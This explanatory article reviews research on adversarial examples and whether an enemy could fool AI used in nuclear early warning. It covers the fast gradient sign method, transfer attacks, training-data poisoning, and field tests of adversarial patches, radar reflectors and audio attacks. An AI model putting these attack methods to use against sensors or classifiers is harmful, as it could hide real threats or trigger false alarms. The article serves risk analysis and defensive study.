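# Adversarial examples and the risk that AI in nuclear early warning could be deceived

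## How missile warning works and how neural networks are fooled

In early warning, satellites, radars, software and crews detect missile launches and report them to a country's leaders. If a nuclear-armed country uses artificial intelligence for part of this work, could an enemy make the AI miss an attack or report one that is not happening?

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, recorded experts' fears that an enemy could subvert such an AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data, or manipulating its inputs. Manipulating inputs means changing what the sensors pick up without altering the software. Existing US warning systems are only semi-automated and still rely on people to interpret the data (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*), so these fears mostly concern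 systems that armed forces have yet to build.

### The warning chain

Satellites with infrared sensors are the first to detect a ballistic missile, by the heat of the gas plume behind it. Different fuels and motors produce different gases at different temperatures, so the plume also helps to identify the missile, according to The Star's *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). Ground-based radars detect the missile later, as it climbs into their view, and track its motion rather than its heat. Together, the satellites and radars give the missile's type, its direction and the height it will reach.

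Crews then have to decide what they are looking at. A 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, divides the job into detection, discrimination and notification (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). Detection means picking a launch out of a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, and notification means passing the result to command centers. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, assesses any threat to North America and warns both governments. Most launches threaten neither country. On a quiet shift, the crews who handle the satellite data at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see six to twenty missiles.

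All this has to happen fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts a missile's flight time at around 30 minutes from Russia and perhaps half that from a submarine near the US coast. Assessment and launch procedures take up much of that time, which leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control, estimated that land-based missiles, which can't be recalled after launch, would fire about two minutes after the order.

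The main safeguard against error is what the US military calls dual phenomenology, which means looking for evidence of a launch from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Sunlight can look like a missile's plume to an infrared sensor, but it does not produce the radar echo of a missile in flight. But radar evidence arrives minutes after satellite evidence, and leaders have hardly any time to wait for it. Strategic Command's 2011 manual also rates a sensor system "green" once it covers 75 percent of the threat area, so even the top rating allows for places that only one kind of sensor watches. The manual describes the rate of anomalous reports as adjustable but adds that the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

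How much an error matters depends on how leaders plan to respond to a warning. They can wait out the attack and retaliate with second-strike forces, the weapons they expect to survive, such as missiles on submarines at sea. Or they can launch under attack, which *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* describes as firing land-based missiles after the enemy's have taken off but before they strike. The United States wrote this option into its war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents. Launching under attack saves missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but leaders must decide from sensor reports alone, before any explosion has confirmed them. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, wrote in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) that the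 procedures then have to be almost automatic, with little or no time to recognize or correct a false alarm.

According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option reply that a president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. This reply is reasonable as long as a false warning looks ambiguous.

### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning satellite system that had formally entered service nine months earlier reported a missile attack from the United States. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the incident. An algorithm processed the satellite data and reported one launch, then several more a few minutes later. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. But operators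 could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and they saw no sign of a launch. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false.

Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, that a real one would have involved far more than a handful of missiles, and that the system was new and known to make mistakes. Ground radar, which would have picked up the missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. A commission reportedly found afterwards that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. The usual guess is that sunlight had reflected off high clouds.

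Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated" in the popular story that Petrov saved the world, because Soviet procedure did not call for launching on such a warning. At most, the leadership would have sent a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order, and the General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In its published doctrine, Russia has since 2020 reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data on a missile launch, although Podvig suspects the underlying procedure has changed little.

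The 1983 case is relevant because the satellite warning was wrong even though the crew could find nothing broken. Machine learning played no part, and nobody was trying to deceive the satellite, but researchers have since learned how to cause errors of that sort in neural networks on purpose.

### Adversarial examples

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes a score for each possible label. It computes these scores using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training on labeled examples. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to the field, reports that Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term. On some sets of photographs, Szegedy's group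 could change the network's label with alterations too small to see.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original input and y its correct label. L(x, y) is the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high score and high when it does not. (Goodfellow and colleagues write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the model's weights.) The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the input, how quickly the loss rises as that number rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The small number ε sets how far each number in the input may move, and x′ is the altered input. The attack raises the loss by changing the input, leaving fixed the weights that training adjusted to lower it.

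Such small changes can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, as a picture of 100 by 100 pixels would, that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and that an attacker can change each input by 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and all 10,000 together add 10.

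If the signs are instead chosen by coin toss, each change still moves the score by 0.001, but about half push it up and half push it down. The average total is zero, and the typical size of the total is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The effect is a hundred times smaller than before, even though every pixel has moved just as far. The gap grows with the size of the input. With a million pixels, the aligned changes would move the score by 1,000 and the random ones by about 1.

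A model can therefore handle random sensor noise well and still fail on a deliberately chosen change of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits by moving each pixel by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink. The digits remained easy for a person to read, but the network mislabeled 89.4 percent of them. Training it on random noise made little difference, with error rates of 86.2 or 90.4 percent depending on the type of noise. Training it on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9 percent. In a photograph, a change of 0.007 per pixel, equivalent to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

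The sum above is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found evidence against it. The original and altered inputs fell in different linear regions, and the network was less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. The method clearly works on deep networks, but the reason is less settled than the sum suggests.

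The digit network's confidence in its wrong answers is more worrying for nuclear warning. Its mistakes had an average confidence of 97.6 percent, and after adversarial training its remaining mistakes still averaged 81.4 percent. A president's plan to hold back when the evidence looks ambiguous offers no protection against a model that is wrong but highly confident. A decade of work on defenses has not solved the problem. Vassilev and colleagues still list adversarial training among the most promising methods, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defenses that seemed effective when first published.

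### Attacks with and without access to the model

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient directly. An attack made with full knowledge of the model, including its weights, is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Some attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

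Black-box attacks often rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model on the same task, uses full knowledge of that model to create adversarial examples, and feeds them to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tried this on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, they got Amazon's classifier to mislabel 96.19 percent of their altered inputs and Google's to mislabel 88.94 percent.

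Those striking numbers come from an easy case. The Amazon target read handwritten digits, the researchers had supplied its training data, and they changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Transfer rates vary widely elsewhere in the paper. Between neural networks of one design, trained on separate portions of the data, at least 49 percent of examples transferred. In a second comparison, Papernot and colleagues made examples on five types of model and tested them on a neural network. It misclassified 38.27 percent of those made on a neural network and far fewer of those made on other types, as few as 0.82 percent for one type. An attacker who guesses wrong about the target's design may therefore fool it only rarely.

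Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change to the input that fools one model tends to fool the others. This weakens the defense of combining several models. When they combined twelve networks, the error rate was still 91.1 percent when the attack targeted the whole group and 87.9 percent when it targeted a single member. All twelve networks received the same image, so adding networks does not provide the independent check that adding a radar to a satellite does.

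### Hidden and phantom attacks

A warning system can miss a real attack (a false negative, or "hidden attack") or report an attack that is not happening (a false positive, or "phantom attack"). For individual missiles, Strategic Command's manual calls a missed launch a "mission failure" and a report of a launch that did not occur a "false report". The US military sometimes accepts more of one error to reduce the other. For short-range missiles in a war zone, where troops have very little time to take cover, it accepts more false reports in return for speed. Hayes notes that the system has to stay nearly free of error when it warns of an attack on the United States itself.

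A hidden attack takes away a country's chance to launch under attack, but leaves it with whatever second-strike forces survive. A phantom attack is most dangerous to a country that is ready to launch under attack, because its response could start a real war. If its leaders waited for explosions before responding, they would learn that the attack was false.

Hiding a real attack and creating a phantom one can be different technical problems. To hide an attack, the attacker alters how real missiles register so that the model gives them any wrong label, whereas creating a phantom requires making the model give one particular label to something harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that examples designed only to cause an error transfer easily between large image models, but examples designed to produce a chosen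 label rarely produce that label on a second model. The distinction disappears if the model has only two labels, missile and no missile, because each input then has only one possible wrong label.

An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives some idea of the difference between random noise and deliberately altered input. They fed random noise to a network trained to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and 93.4 percent of the time it assigned one of the ten a probability above one half. Nearly half of these false detections were frogs, and none were airplanes. To get an airplane, the researchers had to use the model's gradient to alter the noise in the direction that made "airplane" more probable. Each attempt succeeded 24.7 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the ten classes.

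## Geist and Lohn's warning that AI in nuclear systems could be deceived

Geist and Lohn wrote about the AI that nuclear-armed states might have by 2040. They drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16 participants in Santa Monica, 19 in San Francisco and 15 in Arlington, Virginia. They don't name the participants, who included AI researchers, nuclear-weapons experts and US government officials. The paper records informed opinion and contains no experiments on warning systems.

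### The three camps

The participants disagreed about how AI would affect strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate. Geist and Lohn sorted their views into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance, such as finding an enemy's hidden missiles, would remain too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might manage these tasks, or that rivals would believe it could, and some Alarmists wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions entirely. "Subversionists" thought an enemy would be able to trick even a very capable AI. Geist and Lohn suspected they had heard from too few Complacents, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

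Participants at the San Francisco workshop discussed whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that it could. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to produce fakes that another can't tell from real examples. The second group thought most machine learning was inherently vulnerable to manipulation, and that a country could always exploit this to hide its launchers. The Arlington workshop, where most participants worked on nuclear issues or policy, reached no consensus on these techniques. Geist and Lohn thought this might be because few participants knew the technical details.

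### Three ways to subvert an AI

Geist and Lohn gave two reasons why AI is harder to rely on in nuclear war than in everyday tasks. First, no nuclear exchange has taken place, so AI has no real examples to learn from, although they noted that people have the same problem. Second, everyone who uses a navigation app wants it to work, whereas the enemy in a nuclear war wants the AI to fail.

The enemy could hack the system, as it could any computer, and change the data on its way in, on its way out, or between the output and the operator's display. It could also poison the training data. An insider or a hacker could replace some of the data, or the enemy could plant errors in public sources. The enemy might also set a false precedent through its behavior, without touching the data. For example, a country might repeat an exercise until its rival's AI had learned to treat the activity as routine.

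On input manipulation, Geist and Lohn relied on two sources about image recognition. In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy changed images in ways people could not see, making a classifier choose whatever category he wanted. Geist and Lohn took the second source, the 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues on transferability, to show that an attacker needs no access to the trained system, so even a well-protected AI could be vulnerable.

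Taken together, these two results are weaker than they look. Karpathy could choose which wrong answer the model gave because he had its weights. Papernot and colleagues did without the weights, but they sent each target hundreds of queries, which an enemy could hardly do to a working warning system. To hide missiles from an AI with many possible answers, an attacker also needs the wrong answer to be a harmless one, and an input designed to get a particular wrong answer from one model seldom gets the same answer from another.

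Geist and Lohn wrote that manipulating an AI might be harder in nuclear matters than in image recognition, because an attacker may not know all the inputs or all the possible classifications. The inputs also might not be pixels. To mislead an AI that interprets a crisis, an enemy might have to move its forces in a specific pattern or release statements in a specific order. Geist and Lohn said only that such tricks were possible "at least in principle", and they called for more research.

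They were less cautious in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), a short article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that called it "surprisingly simple" to trick an AI when an enemy controls some of its inputs, such as the paint on a vehicle before someone photographs it. But an attacker who paints a vehicle, unlike one who edits an image file, doesn't control the camera, the angle or the light. Lohn later co-wrote a field study of such attacks.

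### How a deceived AI could lead to war

The most dangerous scenario in the RAND paper is an AI advising leaders in a crisis. Geist and Lohn doubted that an AI would directly control any US launcher. But they thought that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military wargames better than any person, and that commanders would then trust its advice at least as much as a human adviser's.

Suppose an enemy studies this adviser and becomes convinced it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI will judge safe, even with missiles on their way. The enemy expects the AI to raise no alarm, so it also expects the other side's leaders not to launch under attack, and its own missiles to destroy many of theirs on the ground. A first strike that used to look suicidal now looks possible, and in a bad enough crisis the enemy might attempt one.

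In Geist and Lohn's scenario, the deceived AI dismisses real missiles, which would hide the attack. Later writers often call this kind of deception "spoofing", a word that suggests a phantom attack, with imaginary missiles on a screen. Geist and Lohn discuss phantom attacks in connection with the Soviet false alarm of 1983, where they present AI as a possible remedy.

Even if the AI works perfectly, an enemy could attack because it wrongly believes it can deceive the system. If the AI recognizes the attack and the victim retaliates, both countries are in a nuclear war. The enemy can't fully test its trick without launching missiles at the other country, and the defender can't prove that no such trick exists. Geist and Lohn wanted any AI with these responsibilities to be rigorously tested against simulated attackers, but they pointed out that this is fully effective only if the testers can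 imagine everything an enemy might try.

The argument is weakest in moving from fooling the AI to escaping retaliation. The enemy would also have to believe that it could destroy the victim's second-strike forces or endure their retaliation. The scenario is therefore most plausible when the victim has few weapons that could survive a first strike. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) expects countries with little confidence in their second-strike forces to be the most likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

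### Deception that protects second-strike forces

Geist and Lohn also described how fooling an AI could make war less likely. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles carried by mobile launchers, which keep moving and would be hard to destroy even with good AI. In a RAND model, a launcher could drive away while a weapon was in flight, so an attacker whose missiles took ten minutes to arrive needed three 475-kiloton warheads to cover a single launcher. But the fear of losing its launchers might be enough to make a country strike first or build more weapons. If the country is confident that it can fool the AI used to find them, it can trust its second-strike forces again.

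Geist developed this idea in a book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher who reviewed the book under the same title, describes two reasons Geist doubts that AI will ever make the battlefield transparent. The first is that some data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, but can't get it from the data, since any evidence for the theory could also be false.

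The second reason comes from the mathematics of computation. Many different arrangements of launchers could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some arrangements, but they also add to the work of finding one that fits them all. This work can grow faster than the available computing power, and an answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved. Lin notes that this result applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and an approximate answer may be good enough if the system's designers have made the right simplifying assumptions.

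Lin also stresses that a country will respond as a rival learns to find its missiles. It knows its own launchers better than the rival does, and it can test decoys and other countermeasures against simulated attacks. The rival has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. Geist concludes that AI would help the hiding side more than the searching side.

An attacker could use the same advantage, since it also knows its own missiles best. But it would have to hide a far larger share of them than a country protecting its deterrent. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that a single surviving weapon could destroy a city, so even a small chance of missing one may be enough to deter a first strike. A country can therefore lose most of its launchers and still deter, but an attempt to hide an attack may fail if the AI recognizes just one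 missile. In 1983, the Soviet system raised the alarm after reporting a single launch.

Geist calls the tools of this kind of deception "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's book in Insight Turkey, says they include AI-generated fakes, false radar signals and physical objects made to trick AI classifiers. In a passage the review quotes, Geist predicts that states will "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness". He titled his conclusion "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism". Others expect AI to favor the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think that a race to build superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

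### AI as a better source of warning

In the RAND paper, Geist and Lohn also wrote that AI could make early warning systems more reliable, so a country ready to launch under attack would be less likely to act on a false alarm. The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after a new AI capability appeared, before its users had learned its limits. Geist and Lohn expected AI to eventually make fewer errors than people, but they worried that a state might take more risks if it trusted its AI to predict escalation.

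Geist and Lohn raised the possibility of giving an enemy a copy of the algorithm that advises on escalation, so that neither side would misjudge what the other would tolerate. This would give the enemy everything it needed for a white-box attack. They acknowledged that the enemy might try to subvert the AI, but argued that designers should assume an enemy will get the algorithm anyway and build a system that stays secure when it does. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this for neural networks.

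### How later writers changed the warning

Horowitz and colleagues cite the RAND paper but focus more on which countries would risk using such AI. They considered machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, partly because adversarial examples had no known fix. They expected cautious government bureaucracies to hold back, but a country that feared for its second-strike forces might go ahead anyway.

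They also report that Chinese officials worry most about missing a real attack, while American officials worry most about a false alarm. This difference affects how an enemy could exploit the AI. If a country sets its system to report anything that might be an attack, an enemy will find it harder to slip real missiles past the AI but easier to trigger a false alarm.

Keeping people in charge does not remove the danger, because people tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it, which is called automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that warning systems should show what the sensors measured. In 1983, Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike",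 although the satellite had detected only a flash.

A blunter warning appears in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a collection Vincent Boulanin edited for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Its summary says an enemy could defeat military AI with "even a simple sensor spoofing trick". One contributor, Jean-Marc Rickli, considers an automated launch unlikely and worries more that an algorithm will give people incorrect information, especially if an enemy can feed it forged data. But on fooling trained models, the contributors cite laboratory work on things like photographs, fingerprints and malware, and they had no more evidence from military sensors than Geist and Lohn did.

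Two other contributors, Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae, expect machine learning to reach supporting systems sooner than the well-protected core nuclear systems. These supporting systems include the satellites that relay images and the simulators that planners use to test strategies. They admit that it is hard to trace a path from tampering with one of these to an unauthorized launch. They see a clearer risk in systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might think it was interfering with a conventional system while the victim saw an attack on its nuclear forces. This also weakens Geist's case for optimism, because a country that blinds the satellites hunting its launchers may also blind its rival's early warning.

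Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, applies the concern to the satellite images that analysts use to check compliance with arms control agreements. In *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a conference poster, she names four threats: data poisoning, model evasion (her term for manipulating the inputs), data inference (learning about a model's training data) and model extraction (copying the model). With a good enough copy, an attacker could prepare a deception knowing nearly as much about the model as in a white-box attack. She recommends controlling access to data and models, making the models more robust and planning for failures, among other defenses.

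In this setting the inputs are pixels, so Geist and Lohn's main reservation about the image experiments is weaker. The analysts also have more than a few minutes to reach a judgment. *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers tried to fool image-recognition software with physical objects, including camouflage patches meant to hide things from aerial cameras. It does not cite Geist and Lohn.

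## Evidence that such attacks are hard to carry out in the field

On December 12, 2022, RAND published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a much calmer assessment than its 2018 paper. Zhang, Hartnett and five colleagues, including Lohn, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from military AI pose less risk than academic research implies. They found such attacks difficult to design and deploy, and thought an enemy could often do better with cheaper methods that don't target AI.

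Zhang and colleagues imagined a military looking for a valuable enemy object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI sorts the data because people can look at only a small share of it, and people then check what the AI flags. To fool the AI, the enemy has to change the object itself or the signals it sends out. Zhang and colleagues left out attacks that alter the data inside the military's own network. Those require a cyberattack, and an enemy with that access could do more damage in other ways than by fooling a classifier.

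### How much the attacker needs to know

The first test used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network that labeled 73 percent of the pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
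| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

The attacker who knew nothing did almost as much damage as the one who knew everything, even though the study's summary gives "high knowledge requirements" as a reason why attacks are hard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 pictures may be so alike that the attacker's substitute model ended up very similar to the target. But when they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

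In this test the attacker could change every pixel, which an enemy can't do to a distant camera's images without hacking the camera. The test therefore doesn't show whether an altered pattern placed in front of the sensor would still fool the AI, which is harder to achieve.

### The Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues studied that problem by driving a Jeep around a remote property in the high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The Jeep carried printed adversarial patches, which are colorful patterns designed to confuse a model that detects objects in images. The researchers used three such models, each trained on a different set of overhead images, and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three.

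When the researchers pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches were much less effective. At a height of around 100 feet, they could make a model detect the Jeep as two objects. Above that height they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

This was a rough test. The study gives no detection rates for the flights, only example images and the approximate height at which the effect disappeared. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

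Surveillance aircraft fly much higher and may watch from hundreds of kilometers away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields, which could protect only something that rarely moves. The 100-foot limit applies only to their camera and patches. The attack depends on how many pixels the patch fills, so a more powerful lens would make the pattern visible again. But the defender chooses the camera, distance and angle. It can also shrink its own images until the pattern blurs away and use a model that recognizes vehicles at that size.

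### A glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that a patch could not hide a moving vehicle even if it worked 99 percent of the time. The AI would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to track it.

According to an endnote, this figure assumes that the video runs at 30 frames per second and that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. If the patch fails in 1 percent of frames, the AI detects the vehicle on average once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds (100 ÷ 30). If the frames are also fully independent, the vehicle's chance of staying hidden for n frames in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 3.3 seconds, 5 percent for ten seconds and about one in 70 million for a minute.

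But frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same vehicle from almost the same angle in the same light, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose that each success or failure lasts ten seconds. If the patch still works 99 percent of the time, the AI detects the vehicle for an average of one ten-second stretch in every 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The chance of staying hidden for five minutes is then 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent, whereas with independent frames it is practically zero. In the extreme case, where the result is the same for a whole flight, the AI never detects the vehicle on 99 flights out of 100 and detects it the entire time on the other.

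The 3.3-second figure is therefore much too optimistic if errors are strongly correlated. Extra seconds of video from the same position add little, so the defender needs a new angle, different light or another sensor. But the 99 percent success rate was a deliberately generous assumption, and the patches on the Jeep fell far short of it at most heights.

### Radar and speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes that a moving radar collects along its path. It works at night, but people need special training to read the pictures, which makes AI attractive. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and identify military vehicles in these pictures. They then simulated the effect of small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots.

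Placing a reflector on each vehicle lowered the model's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for locating vehicles and naming them correctly, from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on pictures with reflectors, its score recovered to 56.

Retraining only helps a defender who has noticed the attack. Zhang and colleagues expected bright spots on a radar picture to draw attention, but they acknowledged that defenders are at a disadvantage against attacks that hide things, because a successful one raises no alarm. They wrote that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, though this is less reassuring if a single success is enough for the enemy.

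A test meant to represent intercepted communications used a public system that recognizes people by their voices. The system identified 82 percent of clips from 100 Mandarin speakers. An adversarial attack that added barely audible static lowered this to 70 percent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent, and a slight cut in the recording's sampling rate, which listeners couldn't hear, lowered it to 32 percent. Only turning down the volume did less damage than the adversarial attack, leaving accuracy at 75 percent.

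This comparison is unfair to the adversarial attack, because its inventors designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise a speaker. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that it could succeed every time at its intended task when they fed the altered audio directly into the software, but it failed when they sent the audio by radio. They also pointed to a newer attack, FAKEBOB, which needed no access to the model's weights and succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air, although in quiet laboratory conditions. They thought attacks on speech systems "could be approaching operational relevance".

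### What the study left out

Zhang and colleagues tested only ways of hiding things. They left decoys to future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. So for nuclear warning, their results are relevant to hiding a real attack but not to faking one. They used small public models and cautioned that success rates would differ for other systems. None of their tests used a missile-warning sensor or any infrared sensor.

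They did find some support for their skepticism about the academic literature. They reproduced many published attacks but failed to reproduce others, and suspected that some researchers had reported only their best examples. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise warns that academic attacks may fail in real situations, and adds that hacking is often more practical for an attacker with access to a system's network. This supports Geist and Lohn's decision in 2018 to treat hacking as a separate danger, since an attacker who can change the image file doesn't need a patch that works outdoors.

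Chen's wargame in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* shows how much a successful deception might hinder an attack, but it doesn't test whether anyone could achieve one. In a simulated air raid, the attackers destroyed an ordinary airfield in six minutes without losing an aircraft. Against an airfield protected by adversarial examples, they took about six minutes just to detect the target, lost four aircraft and gave up. Chen assumed that the adversarial examples worked, by setting the attackers' ability to recognize the airfield to a random fraction between 0.1 and 0.9.

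### Other studies of overhead images

Satellites pass over the same place repeatedly, so a patch meant to fool a classifier of their images has to work in different seasons, weather and light. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) studied this using images of 66 places, each photographed by satellite at least eight times. They had full knowledge of the classifier and digitally added a square patch, 30 to 50 meters wide, to the center of each image.

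A patch designed from a single view produced the intended label in 11.9 to 19.2 percent of pictures, depending on its size. Designing it from four views raised the rate to between 31.3 and 53.1 percent. These rates cover the whole sequence of pictures, including the views used to design the patch, so the rate on new views may have been lower. In one case a patch made the classifier label a helipad as an office building, but failed on a very similar picture of the same helipad.

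Causing any error at all was easier. The largest patches caused classifier errors in 50.8 percent of pictures when designed from one view and 67.3 percent when designed from four. But the conditions favored the attacker, with little cloud, a high sun and a camera pointing almost straight down.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patches outdoors and got better results than RAND. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 meters up, and from a drone at 60 meters. Both heights are above the 100 feet (30 meters) at which RAND's patches stopped working. The patches lowered the model's average confidence that a car was present by 25 to 80 percent, according to the paper's table of results (its text gives an upper figure of 85 percent).

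Du and colleagues gave the attacker more help than an enemy would usually have. They had full knowledge of the model and designed each patch from pictures of the same street or car park where they tested it. They also did not film the cars with printed patches of random patterns for comparison. In digital tests with unaltered weather, random patterns had cut the model's confidence by 22 to 51 percent, so some of the drop outdoors may have come from covering part of the car.

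Strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than a patch on its roof in digital tests but worse outdoors. In the car park, a roof patch cut the model's confidence by about 79 percent for a blue car in the shade but only 25 percent for a white car in the sun. RAND's 3.3-second figure depends on errors being independent from one frame to the next. Differences like these make that less plausible, because a car's color doesn't change between frames and its lighting changes slowly.

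Adversarial patches can also be detected. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a second model to find them. On satellite pictures containing ten patches from earlier papers, it achieved an F1 score of 0.999. F1 falls with both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Van Etten then designed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures. These lowered the average F1 score for finding vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38, but a model trained on ten of the new patches found patches with an average score of 0.68. Because 0.68 is 24 percent higher than 0.55, the paper describes the patches as 24 percent easier to detect than the vehicles they were supposed to hide.

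Two black-and-white patches mostly escaped detection, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suspected that they looked too different from the ten patches in the training set. A defender may therefore catch familiar patterns and miss a new one, as happened with the radar reflectors before retraining. Van Etten left to future work the study of phantom objects, such as a pattern in an empty field that a model mistakes for a full parking lot.

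Zaveri and Maiya (2026), in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, found a similar weakness in 20 models trained to detect manipulated satellite images. The models could usually distinguish images with patches from authentic ones when the test data resembled the training data. They were worst at detecting subtle pixel changes, and they were less reliable on new kinds of manipulation or images from another source. Physical attackers can exploit this weakness only partly, because the subtlest changes require access to the image file.

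### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has weakened RAND's case that such attacks are hard to carry out when the target is an infrared camera, but has changed it little for satellite photographs or radar. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests of patches on and around cars. Their table of outdoor results repeats Du and colleagues' earlier figures, with credit, so it adds no independent field evidence. The highest camera in any of these outdoor tests was on RAND's drone, at 400 feet.

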